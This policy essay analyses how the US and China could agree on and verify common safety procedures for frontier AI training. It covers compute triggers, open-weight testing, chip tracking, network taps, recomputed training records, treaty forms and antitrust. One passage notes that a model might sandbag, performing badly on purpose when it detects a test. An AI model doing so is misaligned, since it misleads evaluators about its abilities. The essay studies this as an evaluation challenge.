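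Fear of Mythos seems to have changed Chinese views more than the chip controls did. Lee writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict access, then became concerned about their own networks. This concern gave them a reason to support common practices on misuse and cyberattacks. The change partly supports the case for negotiating from strength, because an American company revealed the danger by building such a model first. But Chinese officials became concerned because they saw what the model could do, and a safety exchange could also show them that.

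### Which common rules would let China catch up

The two positions conflict much more over some kinds of rules than others. Suppose China is six months behind the United States when both countries adopt one of the following rules.

| Rule | What happens to the six-month gap | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|
| The same waiting period for each new model | It stays about the same | Neither, if chip policy doesn't change |
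| A shared limit on capability | It closes while American developers wait at the limit | Americans who want a lead |
| A freeze at each country's present level | It becomes permanent | China |

A waiting period is therefore the easiest of the three to reconcile with both positions. American companies wouldn't lose their place, and Chinese companies could still overtake them by doing better research. It wouldn't satisfy Trump, who opposes regulation, and if chip controls widened the gap, Chinese officials might blame the waiting period.

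A trigger of 10^26 operations might mostly catch American developers, but it could also be unfair to China. Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, according to CSIS. If that still holds, a model that takes an American developer 5 × 10^25 operations would take a Chinese one between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. Only the Chinese developer would reach the trigger, even though the two models were equally capable. A second trigger based on capability would reduce this problem for both countries.

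### Applying the procedure to open weights

Most of the procedure works the same way for open and closed models until release. The developer of an open model loses control of it at that point, so the tests before release have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a simulated biological attack without AI, 12 do with a model behind the developer's filters, and 30 do with the same model stripped of its safeguards. If the limit is an increase of 10 percentage points, the developer could offer the filtered model as a service but could not publish its weights. Evaluators would have to train the refusals out of a copy before testing it, because attackers can do the same.

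Chinese officials could object that this rule would mostly restrict Chinese companies, which publish more of their best models than American companies do. But it would also apply to OpenAI's open-weight models, and Bessent wants the United States to develop more open-source models to counter China. Both governments therefore have reason to want a rule that allows safe open models. The rule's effect on Chinese companies may also change, depending on how many of their best models they release. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models private, although Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 two months later.

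Fu's argument about outside scrutiny has merit, and the procedure could let outside researchers study a model on the developer's servers for 90 days before the developer publishes the weights, provided nobody finds a serious danger. Even after publication, a very large model would be too big to run on an ordinary laptop. Holding Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each takes at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But criminals can rent chips, and later methods may shrink the model, so its size gives only limited protection.

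As long as most open models pass the stricter test, China's demand to protect them is compatible with a common procedure. The two will be harder to reconcile if capabilities grow faster than safeguards that survive retraining. A Chinese developer might then have to change how it does business and keep its best model private, while an American company under the same rule could continue selling access to an equally dangerous model behind filters.

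## Whether each side could check the other's training runs

Neither government is likely to delay its own companies' training runs if it suspects the other country is secretly skipping the same delay. Each would want verification, which means checking the other's compliance without relying on its word.

Each government would have to check how much training takes place in the other country and whether developers there follow the agreed safety steps, such as testing the model on day 58 of the example run and halting after a bad result. The amount of training is easier to check because training requires chips, buildings and electricity. A safety test leaves few physical traces, and most of the evidence for it is on the developer's own computers.

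According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors checking the amount of training have to account for what the known data centres do and make sure there are no hidden ones. To check the safety steps, they have to confirm that the developer trained the model the way it claims and that the test results are genuine. Anyone trying to cheat would target whichever of these four checks is easiest to get past, so perfect records from every declared data centre give little assurance if a rival can easily hide another one.

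The same researchers, several of them at RAND, describe six "layers" of verification. Three are technical (security features inside chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use) and three are human (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and they are unsure how well the human layers would work.

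Imperfect checks can still discourage cheating if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier example, where two developers were deciding whether to wait and the expected harm was 4, a 50% chance of detection was enough if the penalty was above 2. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to be above 10.

### Counting chips from the factory

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. This would show how many chips a country has and who first bought them. It would also expose companies' expansion plans and perhaps military purchases.

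Parts of such a system exist. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), American licences for some advanced chips require exporters to check their customers and control how the final buyer uses the chips. The licences also cap total shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users. But the United States sets these rules for its own products, and China has no matching right to know where American companies put their chips.

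Smugglers also evade the existing export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes eight smuggling networks that each reported deals worth over $100 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, so two such deals could supply a 5,000-chip cluster.

China's own chip industry will make chips harder to count. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 of a plan for China to meet more than 70% of its semiconductor needs by 2028. Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. American auditors would have to enter those factories to count them, and would also learn how well the industry is coping with US export controls. Beijing would probably find these inspections harder to accept than a safety test.

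### Declared data centres and the view from outside

Each government could give the other a list of its large AI data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and compare the totals with factory records. They would inevitably see something of the building's layout, suppliers and security. The two countries have no such arrangement for AI, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience of checking countries' declarations of nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI inspectors could learn from each of the agency's methods. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but an AI inspector could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a frontier model or forecasting the weather.

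Governments can already learn a lot about each other's training sites without being allowed to inspect them. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* uses public sources to list the largest sites and their power capacity. It projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin site will reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the 50,000-chip cluster in the example would use 75 megawatts. An intelligence agency could probably find a site of that size. A cluster of 5,000 chips would use only 7.5 megawatts, which is well within the range of ordinary data centres and factories.

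Public sources miss large clusters as well as small ones. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and public records as supplements to the six layers.

Spies can add evidence from informants and intercepted messages, and they don't need a treaty to permit it. But a government often can't show this evidence without revealing how it got it, which makes it hard to convince a third country, or even its own public, that the other side cheated. A commenter on the launch post for *AI 2040* put the chance that espionage would find a secret project at over 70%. The commenter was guessing about a project with 100,000 chips in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether spies would find 5,000 chips today.

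### Measuring what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Power meters would show when the chips are busy while revealing almost nothing about the model. Ordinary meters exist, but nobody has a reliable way to convert their readings into a count of operations, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Without one, a developer could keep a run under the trigger by understating how much of its chips' capacity it used. At the example site, a 10% measurement error would leave the work of 5,000 chips unexplained.

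Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, would give more information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would calculate a hash of the data, a short number that changes if even one digit of the data changes and that nobody can use to reconstruct the data. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. A secret project would have to get its training data in and its finished weights out, so there is little room for one if the developer's declared work accounts for all the traffic.

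The hashes themselves reveal hardly anything, but the auditor would learn when data moved and how much, and the secure facility would have access to the content of the samples. The samples might include customers' conversations and the developer's code, so the facility would have to protect both.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connection would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much faster connections between chips would cost about 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million. These could show in more detail what the cluster computes, but they would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to copy. The basic components are already on sale, but the complete system is still a design.

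Séb Krier's worry about government power under Plan A also applies to network taps. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see what happens in American data centres if it wants to, and that taps would let the public and other countries see it too. A tap that releases only hashes would give any government much less information to abuse, and would usually be enough to check a shared safety procedure.

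### Plan A's figures

Plan A includes the most detailed public estimates of how well two governments that distrust each other could track chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding giant data centres and following sales records. The chips would then move to licensed sites, where auditors would check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

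Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's podcast interview, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. They also report that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on chips and roughly agree with Cankaya's estimates for taps.

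The share of computing power that could stay hidden is less certain. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The estimate leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this range. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the hidden project. The project's members say they had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

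These projects are large even though each would have only a small percentage of the world's chips. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so even 0.1% would be 200,000, four times as many as in the example cluster. A project with that many could complete the 90-day run in 23 days, and the median project could complete it in three days.

Plan A can tolerate this because it mainly aims to prevent a secret race to superintelligence, and the project thinks a hidden programme would need more than a decade to get there. A reader of *AI 2040* added that most of the hidden chips might fail after about five years and that the programme would struggle to replace them. But a rule requiring notice of every run above 10^26 operations needs much better coverage than 98.5%, at least if that threshold still applies in 2029.

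Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more cautious estimate. It finds that nobody could verify rules on data centre computations when it was written, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner, even assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training across many small sites.

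Progress since then makes one to two years look optimistic. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on what a minimal working system should include and are finalising papers on its design. The design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* still has to withstand criticism on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Governments would then have to manufacture the devices, inspect each other's versions and install them in working data centres.

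### A hidden run on 5,000 chips

Suppose a developer in either country has 5,000 chips that the other side doesn't know about, as fast as the chips in the example and also running at 40% of capacity. This cluster is a tenth of the size of the one in the example, so it would take 900 days to do the same 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors and spies would have almost two and a half years to find it.

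Better algorithms would shorten that time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that, with each year of algorithmic progress, developers need only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. After one year of such progress, the hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in 150 days. A developer that waited a year to start would finish on day 515, more than a year before one that started immediately and kept using the old methods.

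| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on 5,000 hidden chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 900 days | 50,000 |
| 1 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 150 days | 8,300 |
| 2 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 25 days | 1,400 |
| 3 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4 days | 230 |

This calculation assumes that the sixfold rate continues, that it applies to a run of this size, and that the hidden developer gets every improvement as soon as the best companies do. It also assumes that the developer has enough skilled staff and good data, and that its chips keep working. Some of these assumptions favor the hidden developer. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the run would take 300 days after one year and 100 days after two. The last row in particular extrapolates a long way from a rough estimate.

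Even so, a fixed compute trigger would soon stop working. After one year, training the model from the 150-day run would take only a quarter of 10^26 operations, so the developer could train it openly without sending a notice. To keep covering models of the same capability, the two governments would have to cut the trigger to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Each cut would extend the notice requirement to more companies, universities and ordinary data centres.

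At some point, checking every chip becomes impractical. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that smaller ones could go undetected within the margins of error. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a related problem with home computers and games consoles, which Plan A leaves alone for now. If their production seemed likely to roughly double, the plan might require a limit with tradable permits, or chips redesigned so that nobody can use them to train AI.

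Whether the hidden run matters also depends on what the two countries fear. The developer with 50,000 chips benefits from better algorithms too, so a rival with a tenth of the compute stays behind. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the rival needs about 15 months of progress to make up for having a tenth of the chips. A small hidden cluster is therefore tolerable if Washington and Beijing mainly fear falling behind. It is not if they fear a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because a 15-month delay would not make that model less dangerous.

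Plan A is meant to slow the search for better algorithms, but its policy of publishing research would immediately give any new method to the people running the hidden cluster. By the calculation above, this is a bigger drawback for a shared safety procedure than for a deal aimed only at superintelligence.

The governments could review the trigger every six months instead of fixing it in a treaty, and combine it with a capability trigger for models that inspectors know about. They would also have to inspect more often. With annual inspections, at least two would take place during the 900-day run, but the 150-day run could start and finish between visits.

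### Sealed records that inspectors can recompute

Checking what happened inside a declared run requires a different kind of evidence. The main idea comes from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which adapts an earlier technique called proof of learning for use in AI agreements. The developer keeps a record of the training code, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An inspector picks one interval, starts from the saved weights and repeats the training. If the record is accurate, the result should closely match the next saved copy.

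During the run, the developer would give inspectors a hash of each part of the record. It could still falsify a part before hashing it, but it wouldn't yet know which parts inspectors would choose to check. If it rewrote the record a year later to hide a missed test, the hashes would no longer match.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the training run. Suppose they divide the 120-day run into 2,880 hours and recompute 29 of them, about 1%, chosen at random. If the developer falsified 10% of the record, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one false hour. If it falsified only 1%, they would have a 25% chance. Sampling is therefore good at confirming the rough amount and type of training, but much weaker at finding a single day of forbidden work. Recomputing the sample would take 1.45 million chip-hours, or 60 days at a checking facility with 1,000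 chips.

Baker and colleagues extend Shavit's method from training to the later use of models, and suggest extra tests for code and data designed to make a false record look right. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, describes earlier work in which repeating a computation on identical hardware showed precisely how a model had produced its outputs. This result is encouraging because small rounding differences between chips could otherwise make an accurate record look false. But the check used the same technology as the developer under inspection, so the inspector still had to worry that the technology itself was giving false results.

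Newer designs try to avoid relying on either country's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which ordinary powerful chips repeat the computation, while very simple devices do the jobs that security depends on, such as calculating hashes and comparing results. Each country could build and trust its own simple devices. The checking happens in a room with no outside connection. The working paper version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, adds a way to wipe a computer's memory so that nothing hidden remains, and links to a first test of this by the company Amodo Design. Testing one component is useful progress, but nobody has publicly shown that inspectors can check a rival country's full frontier training run.

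The records would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, including its data, code and weights. A developer would probably accept recomputation only inside a facility that releases nothing but a short result, such as whether two sets of weights match. Sealing the records is much easier to start, because companies could give the other country's government hashes of them now, at almost no cost, without handing over the records themselves. Inspectors could then check some of today's runs once a suitable facility exists.

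### Testing the right model without handing it over

A developer could complete an honest training run, then give evaluators a different, safer model to test. A hash of the model's weights, which serves as a fingerprint, can prevent this. The developer calculates the hash when training ends, and the evaluators calculate it again before testing. If the two hashes match, the evaluators are testing the model the run produced. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so each saved version that evaluators test needs its own hash.

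The calculation is routine, but it's harder to show that the company's staff and customers later use the same model. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two existing technologies that help. Attestation lets a chip prove what it is, such as a genuine Nvidia chip with up-to-date security software. Confidential computing creates a protected area inside the chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there. American companies can use these with their own suppliers and customers, but a Chinese official would have to trust Nvidia, and an American official would have to trust Huawei. Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe problem for this layer.

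For private models, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have inspected and can trust. The developer would bring its encrypted weights, the evaluators would bring their secret test questions, and both would receive only the results. China could then confirm that an American model had passed a biological test without getting the model or the questions. The data centre could be in a neutral country so that neither side controlled the building. The privacy technology partly exists, but the data centre is only a proposal.

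Automated tests would fit there more easily than tests with human participants, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model and release only one score. The biological test described earlier needs 200 novices, half of whom use the model during laboratory work over days or weeks and could remember its answers when they left. The two governments might have to each run these studies at home and exchange only summaries, or use automated tests that are easier to verify but less realistic.

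A secure facility also can't guarantee that the tests are valid. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose, among the open challenges for evaluation. If a model detected a test and sandbagged, the facility could accurately report a low score that understated the model's abilities. Baker and colleagues argue more broadly that inspectors may be able to prove that a model scored below an agreed limit without showing that the limit makes people safe.

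Published models are much easier to check, because evaluators in either country can download and test them. Evaluators can also test products that companies sell online, though a company might recognise the testers and give them special treatment. Neither approach reveals what a company does with a model it hasn't released.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could also interview the engineers, security staff and evaluators who worked on the run. Interviewing them separately might reveal that a test never happened or that managers ignored its result. Nuclear inspectors have experience with this method, and it needs no new technology. But Baker and colleagues point out that it works only if people can't lie convincingly. Interviewers could also use their questions to collect trade secrets, so both governments would want to agree on the topics and have their own official in the room.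 That official's presence would make some employees less willing to talk.

Whistleblowers could be more useful because they choose when to speak and may know about things inspectors never thought to ask about. If 200 employees know that a company skipped an agreed test, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 18%. Real employees influence one another, so a loyal group might keep a secret better than these figures suggest.

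Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and this is true of their basic parts, which are a secure way to send a report, a narrow list of violations and a promise of protection. California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees who report serious dangers to American authorities. A programme between the two countries would be much harder because a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a training run could face charges for revealing state secrets, and an American who told the Chinese government could also go to prison.

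It might be safer for employees to report to a joint office that passes on only the type of violation and the training run involved. Both countries would still have to make such reports legal, and employees would need reason to trust those laws. Chinese employees probably have less reason to, since their courts are not independent of the Communist Party. Washington could therefore learn less about Chinese training runs than Beijing learned about American ones.

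### What could be checked, and when

The table applies these methods to the eight steps of a common procedure. The middle column assumes cooperation from both governments and several years of serious work on the technology.

| Step | Checkable now | Checkable within a few years | Still a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and notice | Whether very large sites exist | Compute used at declared sites | That no cluster of a few thousand chips is missing |
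| Written risk assessment | Whether the summary arrived before the run | Whether the full document has changed since then | Whether the developer was frank |
| Protection of weights | Little beyond the other government's word | Network limits and chip security at declared sites | Staff loyalty |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Results for published weights | Automated test results for private models | Whether the tests bring out the model's full ability |
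| Stop and restart | Very little | Whether training stopped and restarted on the reported dates | Whether the developer really fixed the problem |
| Safety cases | Public conclusions and evidence | The test results behind them | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Incident notices | Incidents that victims or journalists reveal | Incidents that leave traces in sealed records | Incidents that nobody noticed |
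| Records | Dates and fingerprints | Random samples of the training | Small omissions |

A safety exchange needs few of these methods. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to share knowledge of AI risks as verifiable today, provided the sender can tolerate some misuse of what it shares. The two governments could also add sealed records, tests of open-weight models and notices of large runs almost immediately. Neither government could prove that the other had declared everything, but each could compare the other's declarations with what its own intelligence agencies knew.

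A binding rule on halting runs would have to come later. A drop in a site's power use would suggest that a run had stopped, but the developer could give the chips other work or continue the training at another site. Until taps and recomputation are ready, each government would mostly have to rely on the other's report. A developer's refusal to show a record could still count against it, as refusing an inspection does under nuclear agreements.

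People would also have to interpret the evidence. Friedman points out that even Plan A's supposedly trustless system relies on initial declarations, monitoring devices, inspectors, rules for classifying evidence and bodies to settle disputes. If a tap records 3% more traffic than the developer declared, someone has to decide whether the tap miscounted or the developer cheated. The two countries could agree in advance on how large a difference requires an explanation and how quickly the developer must give one.

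Military and intelligence computing would probably be the hardest to open to the other side. Harack and colleagues assume that both countries will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty might have to cover it. Hash-based checks could reveal much less than an ordinary inspection, but a defence ministry would still have to let a rival's device near some of its most secret computers. If the two governments exempted those sites, each could verify that OpenAI and DeepSeek followed a procedure but would know almost nothing about any model the other's military trained.

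## How an agreement could be negotiated and whether it would last

Inspectors can't yet check most of what happens in a training run, so both countries would need a reason to keep the first agreements without inspection. That favours starting with less binding commitments. An agreement could take at least six forms, of which a treaty is the most binding.

### Six forms, from a statement to a treaty

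| Form | Who signs | Who writes the technical text | How it changes as models change | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national statements | Nobody; each government publishes its own text | Each government's staff | New statements, usually at a leaders' meeting | A complaint, or the other side drops its own promise |
| Technical working group | The officials leading the dialogue agree on its mandate | Specialists from agencies and laboratories | At any meeting | The other side stops sending people |
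| Joint test exercises | CAISI and CnAISDA, or CnAISDA's members | The testers | After each exercise | The results don't count, and the exercises may end |
| International technical standard | Nobody; national standards bodies vote | Expert committees, with many company staff | Over several years | Lost certificates or contracts, unless national law adds penalties |
| Agreement among companies | The developers | Their safety staff | Within weeks | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit if the agreement is a contract |
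| Treaty | Both governments, with their legislatures' approval | Diplomats, with specialists writing an annex | A joint commission revises the annex; the main text needs new approval | The other side can suspend its own duties or withdraw |

The lightest form of agreement is a pair of parallel statements, which the two governments have already used. In September each published its own account of the SI Dialogue. Parallel statements can also impose duties. Washington and Beijing could announce on the same day that their developers must give 30 days' notice of any training run above the trigger, and each would enforce its own rule. This would avoid a vote in the US Senate and would be hard to call the "global governance" that Kratsios opposes, but either government could change its statement without the other's consent.

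A working group would supply the details. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. It would define incidents, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notices, and review serious incidents. Their institute, IAPS, called a simple but formal notice system "relatively achievable" in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

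An international standard would take longer. The two countries disagree about the role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), so they are more likely to negotiate a standard in a technical body where both already vote, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Its standards often take about three years to write. If developers need only a sixth as much compute each year for the same capability, a trigger of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 over those three years to cover the same capability. A standard could still define how to count operations or what an incident notice contains, while a body that meets more often sets the trigger.

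A treaty would be the hardest kind of agreement to get because two-thirds of the US senators present would have to approve it. The drafters could put the trigger and pass marks in an annex and let a joint commission update them. New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, let a similar commission agree on some technical changes without another Senate vote.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talking to China but opposes enforceable limits, which it thinks other countries would use to catch up. Its *AI Dialogue with China* points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons under a convention that had no inspections. The Soviet case is a stronger argument against a treaty that nobody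 can check than against rules that come with verification.

MacCarthy and Schonander support cooperation but object to treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They think it's too early for the two governments to agree even on red lines for AI in cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation. If they are right, any agreement to halt training runs that fail a safety test is some way off.

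### A possible order of steps

The negotiators could start with what they already have and add duties as each arrangement proves that it works:

1. The governments name the offices that will send and receive incident notices, agree on classes of incident, and rehearse. They need only September's agreement to begin.
2. A working group agrees on a glossary, a way to count operations and a test protocol. It needs technical staff with a clear mandate, and the rehearsals should already have revealed some words that the two sides understand differently.
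3. Testers in both countries apply the protocol to the same published models.
4. Each government requires its developers to give notice of large runs, using the working group's way of counting.
5. Each government requires the same tests and halts during training. For this they need test results that agree, and a record of notices arriving on time.
6. The governments make these rules binding and add inspections, once the equipment exists.

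The incident channel is the natural place to start because it requires little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the channel rests on shared vulnerabilities and that agreed contact points would help clarify facts early in a crisis (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But as of mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

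The joint exercise would be the first real test of whether the two countries can measure the same danger. Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory each write 200 questions to the same specification, keep them secret, and use them to test Kimi K3. The model gets 40% right on one set and 48% on the other. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With about 770 questions each, the margin would fall to 5 points, and the same gap would probably mean that the two sides were measuring different things. They would need to resolve that difference before either agreed to halt a run over a score.

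Each step should also be useful by itself, because the later ones may never happen. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the two countries would complete the first three about half the time and all six about a quarter of the time.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, surveyed two groups of experts shortly before the September summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that government talks would make real progress) and value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

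Both groups thought cooperation on these topics was valuable, but the former officials were much more doubtful that it would work. They rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

With feasibility and value combined, the leading topics were:

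- models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state groups
- nuclear risk, which the two countries have discussed before

Kimmel recommends a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information on the first three topics and moves on to closer technical cooperation. None of the leading topics is a rule for training runs, though such a rule would include tests for biological dangers.

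The sample is too small to support a precise ranking. If the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.9 points either way for seven people and just over 1 point for six. One former official who changed a rating from 1 to 5 would raise the group's average by almost 0.6. Kimmel also found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, so they may agree with each other more than a wider group would. Because the seven negotiators were all American, the survey is poor evidence of what Beijing would accept.

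The difference between the two groups is more believable than the order of the topics, because it appears on nearly every question and has a likely cause. The officials have watched many talks with China fail, while people who volunteer for unofficial dialogues probably expect dialogue to help. Neither group's experience is an unbiased basis for predicting how a negotiation about a new technology would go.

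### No clear lead agency in either country

The people who understand the models and the people who can make decisions about them mostly work in different places. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and identifies five functions that a government would have to bring together.

| Function | United States | China |
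|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency | Some CnAISDA members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging security risks | National Security Agency, cybersecurity agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning commission (NDRC), industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
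| Political approval | The White House | Xi and other top party leaders |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't block a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out an executive order on AI. Under the order, which concentrates on cyberattacks, the government asks developers of the most capable models for up to 30 days of voluntary access before release. The Energy Department, whose expertise is narrower, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since 2024.

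In China, the internet regulator concentrates on content and data. The foreign ministry can negotiate principles, but it can't direct the planning commission or the military. CnAISDA's members include the right experts, but it is a network with no testing staff of its own. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make a joint exercise with it awkward.

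Suppose OpenAI halts the example run on day 58 because the model has helped novices with a pathogen. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, could explain the result, but Bessent's Treasury runs the talks with China. AsiaOne reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has differed with Bessent over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down in November. If notice of the result went through the trade talks, China's commerce ministry would receive it and would then have to interest the security ministries and find a laboratory able to judge the result. Each handover takes time and gives somebody a chance to hold the notice back.

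Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva talks collapsed mainly because diplomats and White House staff without technical authority ran them. The change of US president is at least as plausible a cause. Either way, a technical office with a permanent role would be more likely to survive the next election than a channel built around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Asia Society expects a mix of expert exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures to take shape over one to two years.

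Companies hold much of the missing expertise, and Kimmel suggests asking for it through a public call for comments, as the US government did for its trade talks with China. The call would cost very little, and the responses could show which safety measures fail unless the other country's government takes part.

### Why companies hesitate to deal with each other directly

An agreement among developers could be the quickest to write and update, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by their effect on competition, under what is called the rule of reason. Under this rule, companies are fairly safe comparing ways of testing a model, but agreeing to delay their next models is riskier because customers may get a worse product for the same price.

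Four subscribers to AI chatbots made this argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, which they hope to extend to subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Agreeing with an essay seems fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but the companies could still owe a large sum because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year and won, the companies would owe $720 million.

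Good motives might not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban kept buildings safe. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason agencies might not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

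Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations, while Altman has said companies need not wait for one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already warned that fear of antitrust action could discourage even joint safety tests. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to reduce that fear, and senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

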